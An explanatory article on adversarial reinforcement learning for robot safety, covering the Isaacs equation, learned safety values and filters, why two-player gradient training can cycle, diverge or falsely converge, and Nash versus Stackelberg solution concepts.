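# Adversarial reinforcement learning for safety: why training can fail to converge and what game theory can guarantee

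## Safety as a game against the worst case

Adversarial reinforcement learning for safety trains a robot, or some other automatic agent, to avoid failure by pitting it against a second agent trained only to make it fail. A walking robot, for instance, practises in simulation while an opponent chooses where and how hard to shove it. Researchers hope that a robot that withstands the worst shoves its opponent can find will also withstand what it meets outside the simulator. The definition of safety comes from the older field of control theory, which treats it as a game between a controller and the worst disturbance it could face. Reinforcement learning, also an older field, is used to solve that game approximately for machines too complicated for exact calculation.

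Two agents that train against each other may never converge, because each one changes the problem the other is solving. They can cycle forever or stop at a point that isn't a solution. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a game-theoretic algorithm and proves that it converges if training starts close enough to a solution. That solution approximates the safety value, a quantity from control theory.

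### Failure, and the states that lead to it

The *state* x of a system is a list of numbers sufficient to predict what it will do next. For a small car, these might be its position, speed, heading and steering angle. At each time step, the controller picks a *control* u, such as a torque or an acceleration, within the limits of the motors. A *disturbance* d, which the controller does not choose, acts at the same time step. Together, x, u and d determine the next state, f(x, u, d).

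The disturbance, d, stands for whatever the model leaves out. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, lists wind, motor wear and modelling error among its sources. The designer doesn't have to specify how likely any of these is, only a fixed *disturbance bound* within which d must lie. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and let the disturbance push its torso with up to 50 newtons, at any point and from any direction. A safety claim for that robot does not cover stronger pushes.

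A looser alternative puts a probability distribution on the disturbance and tolerates a small chance of failure. Hsu, Hu and Fisac think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are warier of it for cars, because many of the events that matter most on a road are rare, and a statistical assessment can easily miss them.

The designer also names a *failure set*, the states that must never occur. For example, Oh and colleagues declared a failure whenever a monitored corner of the robot's torso came within ten centimetres of the ground. A *margin function* g assigns each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or more outside it. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice.

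A state can be outside the failure set and still be unsafe. A drone flying at a wall too fast to turn has a positive margin until it hits, but it can no longer avoid the crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control, because actions that break no rule when the agent takes them can still lead to a state from which it cannot avoid disaster. The margin g measures only the current state, so the controller needs a number that accounts for the whole future.

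### The Isaacs equation

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A state is safe if a single control policy can keep the system out of the failure set forever, under any disturbance within the allowed bound. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) stresses that the same policy must work against every disturbance. Allowing a separate policy for each disturbance would be a far weaker requirement, because each policy could then be chosen with the disturbance known in advance.

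So far the game has only two outcomes, failure or no failure, which gives a learner little to work with. Rufus Isaacs, who worked beside Richard Bellman at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, showed how to replace such a contest with one that has a score. Instead of asking whether a pursuer catches an evader, let the pursuer minimize the closest distance between them and the evader maximize it. Whoever plays the scored game perfectly also plays the original perfectly. For safety, the score of a trajectory is the smallest margin that occurs anywhere along it:

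J = the minimum over all times t of g(state at time t)

The controller maximizes J, and the disturbance, or *adversary*, minimizes it. J depends only on the worst moment, so good behaviour afterwards cannot raise it. The *safety value* V(x) is the value of J from state x when both sides play optimally. It is the largest margin from failure that the controller can maintain forever against the worst admissible adversary.

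V is defined over an endless future, yet it obeys a rule that looks only one step ahead. The smallest margin on a trajectory is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is less. The margin now is g(x). After the controller has chosen u and the adversary d, the system stands at f(x, u, d), and by definition the best that the controller can secure from there is V(f(x, u, d)). The controller picks u to make that number large and the adversary picks d to make it small. Hence the Isaacs equation:

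V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The minimum over d sits inside the maximum over u, so the adversary chooses after seeing the control. This order deliberately puts the controller at a disadvantage, because a real controller has to commit to a torque before the gust arrives and its guarantee can't rely on knowing the gust. In continuous-time systems, the adversary may react to the controls so far but not to future ones, as Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

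The controller can stay out of the failure set forever from any state where V(x) ≥ 0, but the adversary can eventually force a failure from any state where V(x) is negative. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore form the largest safe set that any controller could achieve under the given bound.

Many tasks also ask the robot to get somewhere. For these there is a *reach-avoid* version, with a second function ℓ that is zero or more exactly in the target set. The score of a trajectory is then the best value, over all possible arrival times, of the smaller of two numbers: ℓ on arrival, and the lowest g on the way there. The equation gains one term:

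V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

The inner maximum lets the robot end the game once it has reached the target, so what happens later does not count. Wang and colleagues state their problem in this form.

### An example by hand

A simple example is a system with one state variable, x, whose next value is 2x + u + d. The control u lies between −1 and 1, and the disturbance d lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The system fails when |x| exceeds 1, so g(x) = 1 − |x|. When u and d are both zero, x doubles at every step.

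When x is positive, the controller's best action is u = −1 and the adversary's worst disturbance is +0.4, so the next state is 2x − 0.6. This is no larger than x as long as x is at most 0.6. Under these moves, a system that starts at exactly 0.6 stays there, but if it starts at 0.601, the excess over 0.6 doubles at each step and the system fails on the ninth. By symmetry, the largest safe set is |x| ≤ 0.6. The adversary can force failure from any state with |x| between 0.6 and 1, even though the margin there is positive.

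When |x| ≤ 0.4, the controller can aim for zero, but the adversary can always push the next state to a distance of 0.4 from zero, so the safety value V is 0.6. When |x| is between 0.4 and 0.6, the state is farthest from zero at the start, so V = 1 − |x|. V is still 0.4 at |x| = 0.6, but just beyond that it jumps to below zero.

Without a disturbance, the whole range |x| ≤ 1 would be safe, since full thrust at x = 1 holds the system at 1. With a disturbance bound of 0.5, the safe set shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.5. With a bound of 0.6, no state is safe. Even from x = 0 and against the best control, the adversary can drive the state to 0.6, then 0.8, then 1.2. The controller cannot keep the state near zero because the adversary chooses d after seeing u, and d alone can move the state 0.6 away. If the controller could see d before choosing u, it could cancel part of each push and hold |x| ≤ 0.4.

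| Disturbance bound | Largest safe set, adversary moves second | Largest safe set, controller moves second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | \|x\| ≤ 1 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| 0.4 | \|x\| ≤ 0.6 | \|x\| ≤ 0.6 |
| 0.5 | \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | \|x\| ≤ 0.5 |
| 0.6 | none | \|x\| ≤ 0.4 |

For small disturbances the order of moves makes no difference in this system. At 0.6 it decides whether any safe state exists.

### What a safety filter does with the value

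V allows a robot's safety to be handled separately from its task. A *safety filter* is a monitor that runs alongside the task policy and checks the control the policy proposes at each step. If the next state would still have V ≥ 0 under the worst disturbance, the filter leaves the control unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the *fallback*, the control that maximizes the worst-case value.

In the example, the filter passes any control between −0.2 and 0.2 at x = 0, only controls between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and only −1 at the edge, x = 0.6. Engineers can build the filter without considering the task and the task policy without considering safety, so they can keep the same filter whenever the task changes.

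A filter that switches only at the last moment tends to jerk the robot back and forth between task and fallback. A gentler filter limits how far the safety value V may fall in one step and chooses the control closest to the proposed one within that limit. The difference in safety can be large when V is only an approximation. In 50 simulated trials with the four-legged robot under adversarial pushes, Oh and colleagues found that the task policy stayed safe in 16% of trials without a filter, 38% with a last-moment filter, and 100% with the gentler filter.

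*Human-AI Safety* proposes extending such filters from robots to conversational AI. It gives the hypothetical example of a system that amends its own advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before a user is harmed.

### Why exact solutions stop at about six variables

The standard way to solve the Isaacs equation is to lay a grid over the state space, set V = g at every grid point, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each round accounts for one more future time step. In the example with a bound of 0.4, the region where V ≥ 0 starts as |x| ≤ 1 and shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, approaching 0.6.

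A grid over one variable is easy to handle, but each further variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 101 points along each axis, six variables need over 10¹² points, which take up about 8.5 terabytes of memory at eight bytes a value. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac solved a race car with five variables on a grid of about 91 million values, or about 39 points per axis. At that resolution, the 36-variable quadruped would need around 10⁵⁷ values.

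Hsu, Hu and Fisac put the practical limit at six continuous variables, and Wang and colleagues put it at five or six. Splitting a system into parts, starting from a better first guess and building special hardware have raised this limit only slightly. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) still treats computing the exact grid value as infeasible for a drone with ten state variables.

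### Learning the value instead

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in future. For a robot, the policy is usually a neural network that maps states to actions. Many current methods train two networks side by side. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates how good a situation is, and the actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates more highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument" and warns against treating it as a second agent. A faulty critic still does damage, because the actor is trained to raise the critic's estimates even when they are wrong.

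The safety game uses three networks: an actor for the controller, with parameters θ, an actor for the adversary, with parameters ψ, and a shared critic, with parameters ω. The critic's output Q(x, u, d) estimates the safety value of the state that follows when the players choose u and d in state x. Training adjusts θ to raise this estimate and ψ to lower it. This requires only a simulator that returns the next state, not a grid or the formula for f, and it fits the networks to states that occur in play. For the race car, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac reported 69,634 network parameters taking up 284 kilobytes, compared with 0.7 gigabytes for the grid.

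The Isaacs equation as it stands is poorly suited to training a critic because it has too many solutions. Suppose that the margin never falls below −1. Then the constant function V = −5 satisfies the equation everywhere, because the smaller of g(x) and −5 is always −5. A grid solver avoids these wrong solutions by starting from V = g and working downwards. A neural network starts from random weights, and nothing steers it to the right solution. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the operation on the right-hand side is not a contraction, meaning that applying it does not reliably bring two different guesses closer together.

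The repair, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) credits to work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019, is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

We can read the discounted equation as a game that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. If the game ends, the current margin is the final score. Each update multiplies the gap between any two guesses at the solution by at most γ, which is less than 1, so the equation has exactly one solution. As γ approaches 1, that solution approaches the true safety value.

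It is easy to underestimate how close γ must be to 1. In the one-dimensional example, with the margin cut off at −1, failure is unavoidable from x = 0.65, since under best play the state moves to 0.70, 0.80, 1.00 and 1.40. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value at x = 0.65 is about −0.54, which is correctly negative. With γ = 0.5, it is +0.23, because a failure four steps away has little weight when the game is likely to end before then. A filter that relied on this value would let the robot proceed.

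Training turns the discounted equation into a regression. The simulator plays, and the program stores each step as a record of the state x, the actions u and d, the next state x′ and its margin g′. It then draws old records at random and moves the critic's estimate Q(x, u, d) towards the target

(1 − γ) g′ + γ min{ g′, Q(x′, u′, d′) }

where u′ and d′ are the actions that the two actors would now choose in x′. The actors thus stand in for the maximum and the minimum in the equation. To keep the target from lurching about, a slowly changing copy of the critic supplies the Q inside it.

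The MAGICS paper prints a different discounted equation, with (1 − γ)g(x) as one of the two entries of an outer minimum when it should be an added term. Wang and colleagues cannot have meant this, because the entry shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, and no state could then have a clearly positive value. Their training loss uses the target given above, as does that of Oh and colleagues two years later. The MAGICS loss also omits the target function ℓ, so it trains for avoiding failure but not for reaching a goal.

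The adversary's second-mover advantage is harder to carry over. In MAGICS, the adversary's network receives only the state, so this advantage has to come from how the two sides learn. In the work of Oh and colleagues, the adversary's network also receives the control, so it can react to each action directly.

Wang and colleagues call the whole procedure *neural safety synthesis*. In control engineering, "synthesis" means computing a controller from a specification, and here neural networks do this before the robot is switched on. A safety filter then uses the results, with the critic replacing the exact V in the monitor and the controller's actor serving as the fallback. The guarantee that came with the exact V no longer holds, so some filters check the learned policy again while the robot runs.

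The exchange makes it possible to handle problems with more dimensions. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) learned safety values for benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. Their method requires control and disturbance to enter the dynamics in a simple, additive way. They chose it partly because they object that in reinforcement learning the adversary is still changing while the controller learns to beat it.

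## Why training each side separately can oscillate

Feng and colleagues' complaint about a changing adversary applies to any method that trains the two players together. The simplest methods ignore the problem. Each player takes its opponent as it is now, works out which small change to its own parameters would help it most, and makes that change. With a step size η, the updates are:

θ ← θ + η ∂J/∂θ

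ψ ← ψ − η ∂J/∂ψ

The derivative ∂J/∂θ measures how J responds to the controller's parameters while the adversary's stay fixed, and ∂J/∂ψ does the same with the roles reversed. In *interaction-agnostic training*, each player follows its own gradient and ignores how its change will alter what the other learns. This is also called *gradient descent-ascent*, because the adversary steps down the gradient of J and the controller steps up it. The players can update simultaneously or take turns, and a turn can last one step or thousands. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) uses *descent-ascent* to mean strict one-for-one turns and treats it as a baseline.

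In *From Gambits to Assurances*, a two-page research summary for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Hu (2025) writes that "interaction-agnostic training" can cause "severe oscillatory behaviors" and fail to ever reach a useful policy. The summary gives no data for this claim and cites the MAGICS paper, of which Hu is joint first author, for a solution.

### The 2017 scheme

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues set the pattern for most later work. They wanted policies that would keep working when moved from a simulator to the real world, where friction and mass never exactly match the simulator's values. They treated all such errors as extra forces on the robot and let a second network choose the forces. The payoff was the ordinary sum of rewards over an episode, rather than the smallest safety margin.

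Both networks start with random parameters. The controller first trains against a frozen adversary for a set number of updates. Then the adversary trains against a frozen controller, with the sign of the reward reversed. The two phases repeat "until convergence", but the paper has no proof that training converges. In the experiments, training ran for 100 iterations on a pendulum balanced on a cart and 500 on four simulated walking, hopping and swimming bodies.

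Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task against an adversary, from different random starts, and compared them with baseline policies trained by the same optimizer without an adversary. With no disturbance at test time, their best policy for a two-legged "half-cheetah" scored 5,444 against the baseline's 5,093, and their best walker scored 5,854 against 5,418. The hopper and the swimmer scored about the same either way. The adversarially trained policies also coped better with changed masses and friction, and with a new adversary trained to beat them. The adversaries learned some subtle tactics, such as pushing an upright pole in the direction of travel when the cart beneath it was already moving fast, so that the cart had to speed up even more to stay underneath.

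The paper lists better "training stability" among its findings, measured as the spread of final scores across random starts. This need not contradict Hu, because fifty runs can all end with good scores while the two players in each run are still changing their strategies in response to each other. The paper also warns that learning becomes unstable when the adversary can apply very large forces.

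### ISAACS

ISAACS, the method of Hsu and colleagues, applies adversarial training to the safety value. It begins by training a controller with no disturbance, and then an adversary against that fixed controller. After this warm start, the two train together in a loop:

1. The program picks a random starting state and draws an opponent from a *leaderboard*, a short list of the strongest adversaries so far. The current controller plays a simulated game against it, and every step goes into the store of old records, called the *replay buffer*.
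2. The critic and the adversary update their parameters at every gradient step. The controller updates only at every τ-th step, where τ is a whole number set in advance.
3. From time to time, the program plays the current controller and adversary against everyone on the opposing leaderboard, ranks all the policies by win rate, and drops the worst from each list. Adversaries that win more often are more likely to be drawn in later games.

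The leaderboard discourages the controller from specializing against one opponent. The controller's slower updates give the adversary a steady target and preserve the adversary's advantage of moving second. ISAACS is therefore only partly interaction-agnostic. Its design sets which player follows the other, but neither player's gradient accounts for the other's response. Wang and colleagues describe it as a method of "individual gradients and alternating optimization".

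Hsu and colleagues tested the method on their five-variable race car, where they could check the learned policies against the correct answer from the grid solution. The simulated car was half a metre long and drove on a road 1.2 metres wide with five obstacles. The adversary could disturb all five variables: the two position coordinates, speed, heading and steering angle.

The critic's false-safe rate was 1.4% and its false-unsafe rate was 20.4%, so it erred mostly on the side of caution. Against the true worst-case disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states in which a perfect controller would have survived. Of the states where the controller failed in the true worst case, 12% appeared safe against the learned adversary, which is one reason ISAACS adds a separate check at runtime. Controllers trained with no disturbance or with random disturbances got worse quickly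 as the disturbance bound rose. The ISAACS controller trained with the largest bound came close to the grid solution, which would be unlikely if training had cycled badly.

### A game that never settles

In the simplest game where descent-ascent fails, each player chooses a single number and the payoff is J = θψ. A penalty kick is a reasonable illustration. Let θ be how far the goalkeeper, in the controller's role, leans to the left, with negative values for the right. Let ψ be how far the kicker favours the left, with the same sign convention. J is positive when the goalkeeper leans towards the kicker's side and negative when he leans away. The solution is θ = ψ = 0, where neither player favours a side and neither can gain by changing alone.

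The goalkeeper's gradient is ∂J/∂θ = ψ, and the kicker's is ∂J/∂ψ = θ. If both move at once with a step size of 0.1, then:

new θ = θ + 0.1ψ

new ψ = ψ − 0.1θ

Suppose the goalkeeper starts at 1 and the kicker at 0. The kicker drifts right, away from the goalkeeper. The goalkeeper follows, but by the time he has crossed the middle, the kicker is far to the right, so the goalkeeper keeps going. The kicker then turns back to the left, and the chase repeats in the other direction.

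| Step | Goalkeeper θ | Kicker ψ | Distance from the solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | −1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | 0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 1.37 |

After one lap they are back where they began, only further out. Squaring and adding the two updates shows why. The cross terms +0.2θψ and −0.2θψ cancel, leaving

(new θ)² + (new ψ)² = 1.01 (θ² + ψ²)

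The squared distance grows by 1% at every step, wherever the players are. After 100 steps, the distance itself is about 1.64 times what it was. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't reverse it. With a step size of 0.01, a lap takes ten times as many steps and increases the distance by about 3% instead of 37%.

Taking turns helps a little. If the kicker reacts to the goalkeeper's new position rather than his old one, the quantity θ² + ψ² + 0.1θψ stays constant, so the players move around the solution forever in a slightly squashed circle, without converging to it or spiralling away.

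In this game, training each side for longer against a frozen opponent, as in the 2017 scheme, can drive the players away from the solution. While the kicker is frozen, the goalkeeper's gradient never changes, so 25 steps of 0.1 amount to one step of 2.5. With turns of fewer than 20 steps, the players still circle the solution, but with turns of 25 steps, each round multiplies their distance from it by about four.

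*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) plots this game with both numbers confined between −1 and 1. Descent-ascent never settles, although the average of the points it visits approaches the solution. The average is of limited use to an engineer, who has to install one controller.

### What each gradient leaves out

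The goalkeeper's gradient is correct for the kicker he faces now. It omits the effect of his own move on the kicker's next one. If ψ will change in response to θ, the full effect of θ on the payoff is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dψ/dθ) ∂J/∂ψ

and interaction-agnostic training uses only the first term. In the penalty game, the kicker's next step takes him to ψ − 0.1θ, which makes the payoff θψ − 0.1θ². The derivative of this with respect to θ is ψ − 0.2θ. The extra −0.2θ reflects the fact that leaning to one side sends the kicker to the other, and it pulls the goalkeeper back towards the middle. If the goalkeeper alone includes this term, the spiral turns inward and the distance falls by about 40% in 100 steps.

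The game J = θψ is also an unusually hard case because it has no penalty for extreme choices. If we add a small penalty for each player, so that J = θψ − 0.05θ² + 0.05ψ², plain simultaneous steps of 0.1 shrink the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1% a step instead of growing it. Training can therefore converge even when each player's update ignores the other's response. Whether it does depends on how strongly the players' choices are coupled, compared with how strongly the payoff penalizes each player for moving away from the equilibrium.

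### Cycling, divergence and false convergence

When training cycles, the players repeatedly pass through the same strategies, so the quality of the final controller depends on when the engineer stops. When it diverges, the parameters keep moving away from the solution. A network with bounded outputs cannot do this indefinitely, so a diverging robot controller will probably end up switching between extreme actions, which can look like cycling.

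Training can also settle on a point that is no solution at all. Take the payoff

J = −1.5θ² + 2θψ − 0.5ψ²

and start both players at 1. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, each player's number shrinks by 10% per step, and training converges smoothly to θ = ψ = 0. Both gradients are zero there, and J = 0. But if θ stays at 0, the payoff is −0.5ψ², so the adversary could lower it by moving in either direction. The adversary is at the top of a hill that it is supposed to be descending. It stays there because whenever it edges away, the controller's reaction changes its gradient and brings it back.

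This may be the most dangerous of the three for safety. Training looks finished because the learning curves are flat, but the reported payoff is better than the controller could secure against an adversary that made full use of its options. Wang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, such a false solution becomes unstable if the adversary learns fast enough. In this example, the adversary would have to learn about three times as fast as the controller.

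### What reinforcement learning adds

Both players know J exactly in these small games, but in reinforcement learning they have only the critic's estimate, which is always somewhat out of date. The critic learned from games between earlier versions of the two actors, and its training targets come from a slowly changing copy of itself, which adds to the lag. In the penalty game, for example, if both players use the gradient from one step earlier, the squared distance grows by nearly 3% per step instead of 1%, and after 100 steps the distance is about four times its starting value.

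Replayed data adds another kind of delay. When the ISAACS controller updates, it takes both the state and the disturbance from the replay buffer, so it improves against a mixture of past adversaries, and the adversary improves against past controls. MAGICS still takes states from the buffer, but both actions come from the current actors. Wang and colleagues present this explicit coupling as a difference from ISAACS.

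Keeping old opponents can also stabilize training, for the same reason that the average converges in the penalty game. In work by So and colleagues, the controller trains on a buffer of all the worst cases found so far. When they removed the buffer, training became unstable on one of their test problems. Their adversary chooses difficult starting conditions, so the result may not fully apply to adversaries that push the robot at each step.

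Training can also oscillate because networks forget. A network that adapts to its latest opponent can lose its defence against an earlier one, and the adversary can then return to the old attack. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), this happens when the controller trains too long against a fixed adversary and overfits to it, which makes training oscillate. An adversary that changes too rapidly also makes training unstable, according to the survey. The ISAACS leaderboard addresses forgetting by bringing back old adversaries that still win.

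Sometimes the agent never starts learning. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the agent could not obtain any reward if the adversary was present from the beginning, so it first trained alone until it had learned basic skills. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason. If a system is hard to stabilize, learning to destabilize it is easier than learning to keep it stable. A strong adversary then biases the data, since a robot that always falls at once provides few examples of recovery. The paper adds that the final policy can even be less robust as a result.

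### A linear system that training can destabilize

*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) provides the clearest evidence of failure in a control problem. It applies the 2017 scheme to *linear-quadratic* systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the two players' actions, and the costs are quadratic. The exact solution of this game is known. The study also used exact gradients, so noisy data could not have caused any failure.

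Their main example has a single state variable x. The controller's strategy is one number K and the adversary's is one number L, and each player acts in proportion to x. The next state is

(2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) x

and it dies away if the bracket lies between −1 and 1. At each step the controller pays x² plus the square of its own action, minus 2.0736 times the square of the adversary's action. The controller minimizes the total cost, which is the same as maximizing J if J is the cost with its sign reversed. The adversary has no fixed bound here. What restrains it is that its effort counts in the controller's favour. The solution is K ≈ −5.50 and L ≈ 0.88.

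Without an adversary, any K between about −8.2 and −3.8 keeps the system stable. Zhang and colleagues started from K = −4.6, well inside this range, with L = 0, which makes the bracket 0.63. They froze the controller and trained the adversary. L rose steadily until it passed about 2.5, where the system becomes unstable. The state then grows without limit, the cost is no longer well defined, and learning can't continue. The adversary has no best strategy against this controller, because pushing harder always raises the cost. The step size was 10⁻¹⁰, so the instability did not come from overshooting a solution.

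To rule this out, the controller must be *robustly stabilizing*. Roughly, the harm that a disturbance does must always be smaller than the effort it costs the adversary. For this system the worst-case ratio of the two, on a suitable scale, is

(0.15 / 1.44) √(1 + K²) / (1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|)

where 1.44 is the square root of 2.0736. At K = −4.6 the ratio is 1.33, so the adversary gains more than it spends. The ratio is below 1 only when K is between about −6.66 and −4.95, which is less than half of the range that is stable without an adversary.

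Training can fail even from a good starting point if the players take long turns. Zhang and colleagues started again from K = −6.6, where the ratio is 0.95, and gave each player turns of 100 updates. The adversary converged to its best reply, L ≈ −2.56. They then froze the adversary and trained the controller, which this time drove the system towards instability, even with tiny steps.

With L frozen at −2.56, the adversary's effort subtracts about 13.6x² from the controller's cost at each step, while the state itself adds only x². A large state therefore lowers the total cost as long as the controller's own action is small, so the controller learns to let x grow. This benefit depends on effort that the adversary would stop making as soon as it could learn again.

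The fix is to start with a robustly stabilizing controller, update it one small step at a time, and train the adversary after each step until it reaches its best reply. Zhang and colleagues prove that every controller in this sequence remains robustly stabilizing and that the sequence converges to the solution. To find a starting controller, they take any controller that is stable without an adversary and adjust it until the ratio falls below 1.

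After this adjustment, much simpler methods often worked too. From the repaired version of K = −4.6, alternating one controller step with one adversary step reached the solution quickly, and in other tests even simultaneous steps of equal size did. But training from a robustly stabilizing start sometimes failed when the adversary took several steps per controller step. Which starting points descent-ascent needs remained an open question.

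Not all of this carries over to neural networks. In the linear-quadratic game, every point where both gradients vanish is a true solution, so false convergence can't occur. ISAACS gives its adversary a hard bound, so the adversary can't keep pushing harder as it does in the first example. But ISAACS starts from a controller trained without disturbance, which corresponds to the weaker of the two conditions, the one that K = −4.6 satisfied.

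### How common the failure is

Wang and colleagues write that naive adversarial training can oscillate severely, but their experiments do not measure oscillation. For the half-cheetah, they plot the reward during training over five random seeds. They describe both MAGICS and the baseline, which uses the same learning rate for all the networks, as having converged, but the baseline converged to a much lower reward. The lower reward is evidence that the baseline reached a worse solution, which fits false convergence at least as well as cycling.

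Reward curves are a poor way to detect cycles. In the penalty game with alternating turns, the payoff averaged over a lap is close to zero, which is also its value at the solution. Averaging several runs that are at different points of the lap would flatten the curve further. A better test is to save controllers and adversaries throughout training and play every controller against every adversary. If training is cycling, later controllers will lose to old adversaries that earlier controllers could beat. Hsu and colleagues already run such matches to maintain the leaderboards in ISAACS, but they use the results to choose opponents, not to look for cycles.

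More recent papers also describe this kind of training as unstable, but they don't establish how often it is. In *MADR*, Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025) call adversarial actor-critic training "often brittle" and say ISAACS can be unstable or need too much data in complex problems. The dynamics of the 2017 scheme are often unstable in practice, according to So and colleagues, who cite earlier work. Both papers make these remarks to motivate a new method. The direct measurements in the paper by So and colleagues are the plot of the penalty game and the test without the buffer.

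Cycling is thus certain in the penalty game, and divergence is well established for linear systems with a bad start or badly chosen turns. For neural controllers, the evidence is mostly reports that training failed or needed safeguards, such as a warm start or a store of old opponents. However, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 good policies per task, and ISAACS produced a nearly optimal race-car controller. None of these papers reports what fraction of training runs cycle, so the claim that the problem is severe for robots is plausible but unquantified.

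## What counts as a solution

Training can converge without reaching a solution. In the earlier example of false convergence, both gradients were zero, but the adversary was at a local maximum of the function it was supposed to minimize. To distinguish such a point from a solution, we need a definition of a solution, and game theory has several. They differ in who moves first and in how far from its current strategy each player may search for a better one.

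### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Since the controller maximizes J and the adversary minimizes it, (θ*, ψ*) is a Nash equilibrium if

J(θ, ψ*) ≤ J(θ*, ψ*) ≤ J(θ*, ψ) for every θ and every ψ

Here neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* belongs to a game with an order of play, in which the leader chooses first and the follower sees the choice and makes its best reply. If the controller leads, a choice of θ is worth only what the adversary's reply leaves of it:

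φ(θ) = min over ψ of J(θ, ψ)

The controller picks the θ that makes φ largest, and the equilibrium is that θ together with a best reply to it.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the game J = sin(θ + ψ), in which the outcome depends on who moves first. Whoever moves second can set the sum θ + ψ to any value, so J is −1 if the controller moves first and +1 if the adversary does. The game has no Nash equilibrium, because wherever both gradients are zero, J is at a maximum or a minimum in both θ and ψ, and one player can do better by changing its parameter.

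The order would not matter if J were concave in θ and convex in ψ, but payoffs from neural networks are usually neither. Jin and colleagues show that a Stackelberg solution still exists if J is continuous and each player chooses from a closed and bounded set. A Nash equilibrium may not exist under these conditions.

### Why the controller leads

The adversary moves second in the Isaacs equation. The same order applies to whole policies, with the controller as the leader, because an engineer fixes the controller's weights before the robot encounters any wind. Jin and colleagues see this order in training image classifiers against attack, where one player picks a classifier and the other then picks noise to defeat it. Wang and colleagues also treat the controller as the leader.

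When one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, moving first never helps, and the controller leads only because a worst-case guarantee requires it to. Leading can be an advantage when the players' interests are only partly opposed. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) simulates such a case, a market with two firms in which the firm that moves first profits from doing so.

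### Local solutions and how to test for them

Finding a global equilibrium of either kind is NP-hard in general. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves that no efficient method of the gradient-descent type can find even approximate stationary points, a much weaker target. Researchers therefore study convergence to local solutions instead.

A *local Nash equilibrium* only has to withstand small changes by either player. The local version of a Stackelberg equilibrium needs more care, because it has to specify how far the follower may move in reply to a small move by the leader. In the definition by Jin and colleagues, if the leader moves by at most δ, the follower may reply within a distance h(δ). This distance can be larger than δ but must shrink to zero along with it. A point is a *local minimax point* if the adversary has no better choice nearby and if,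 for every small move by the controller, some nearby reply brings J back to its old value or lower. (The name comes from papers in which the leader minimizes.)

Derivatives give a practical test. Suppose each player has a single parameter and both gradients are zero at some point. If θ and ψ now stand for distances from that point, then close to it

J ≈ J* + ½aθ² + bθψ + ½cψ²

If c is positive, the adversary's best reply to θ is ψ = −(b/c)θ. Substituting this reply gives J* + ½(a − b²/c)θ², so θ = 0 is a maximum for the controller if a − b²/c is negative.

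With many parameters, a, b and c become matrices of second derivatives. A matrix of this kind is positive definite if J curves upward in every direction and negative definite if it curves downward in every direction. A *strict local minimax equilibrium*, also known as a *differential Stackelberg equilibrium*, is a point where

1. ∇θJ = 0 and ∇ψJ = 0,
2. ∇²ψJ is positive definite, and
3. ∇²θJ − ∇θψJ (∇²ψJ)⁻¹ ∇ψθJ is negative definite.

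A *strict local Nash equilibrium* has the same first two conditions, but the third requires only that ∇²θJ be negative definite, which doesn't account for the adversary's reply.

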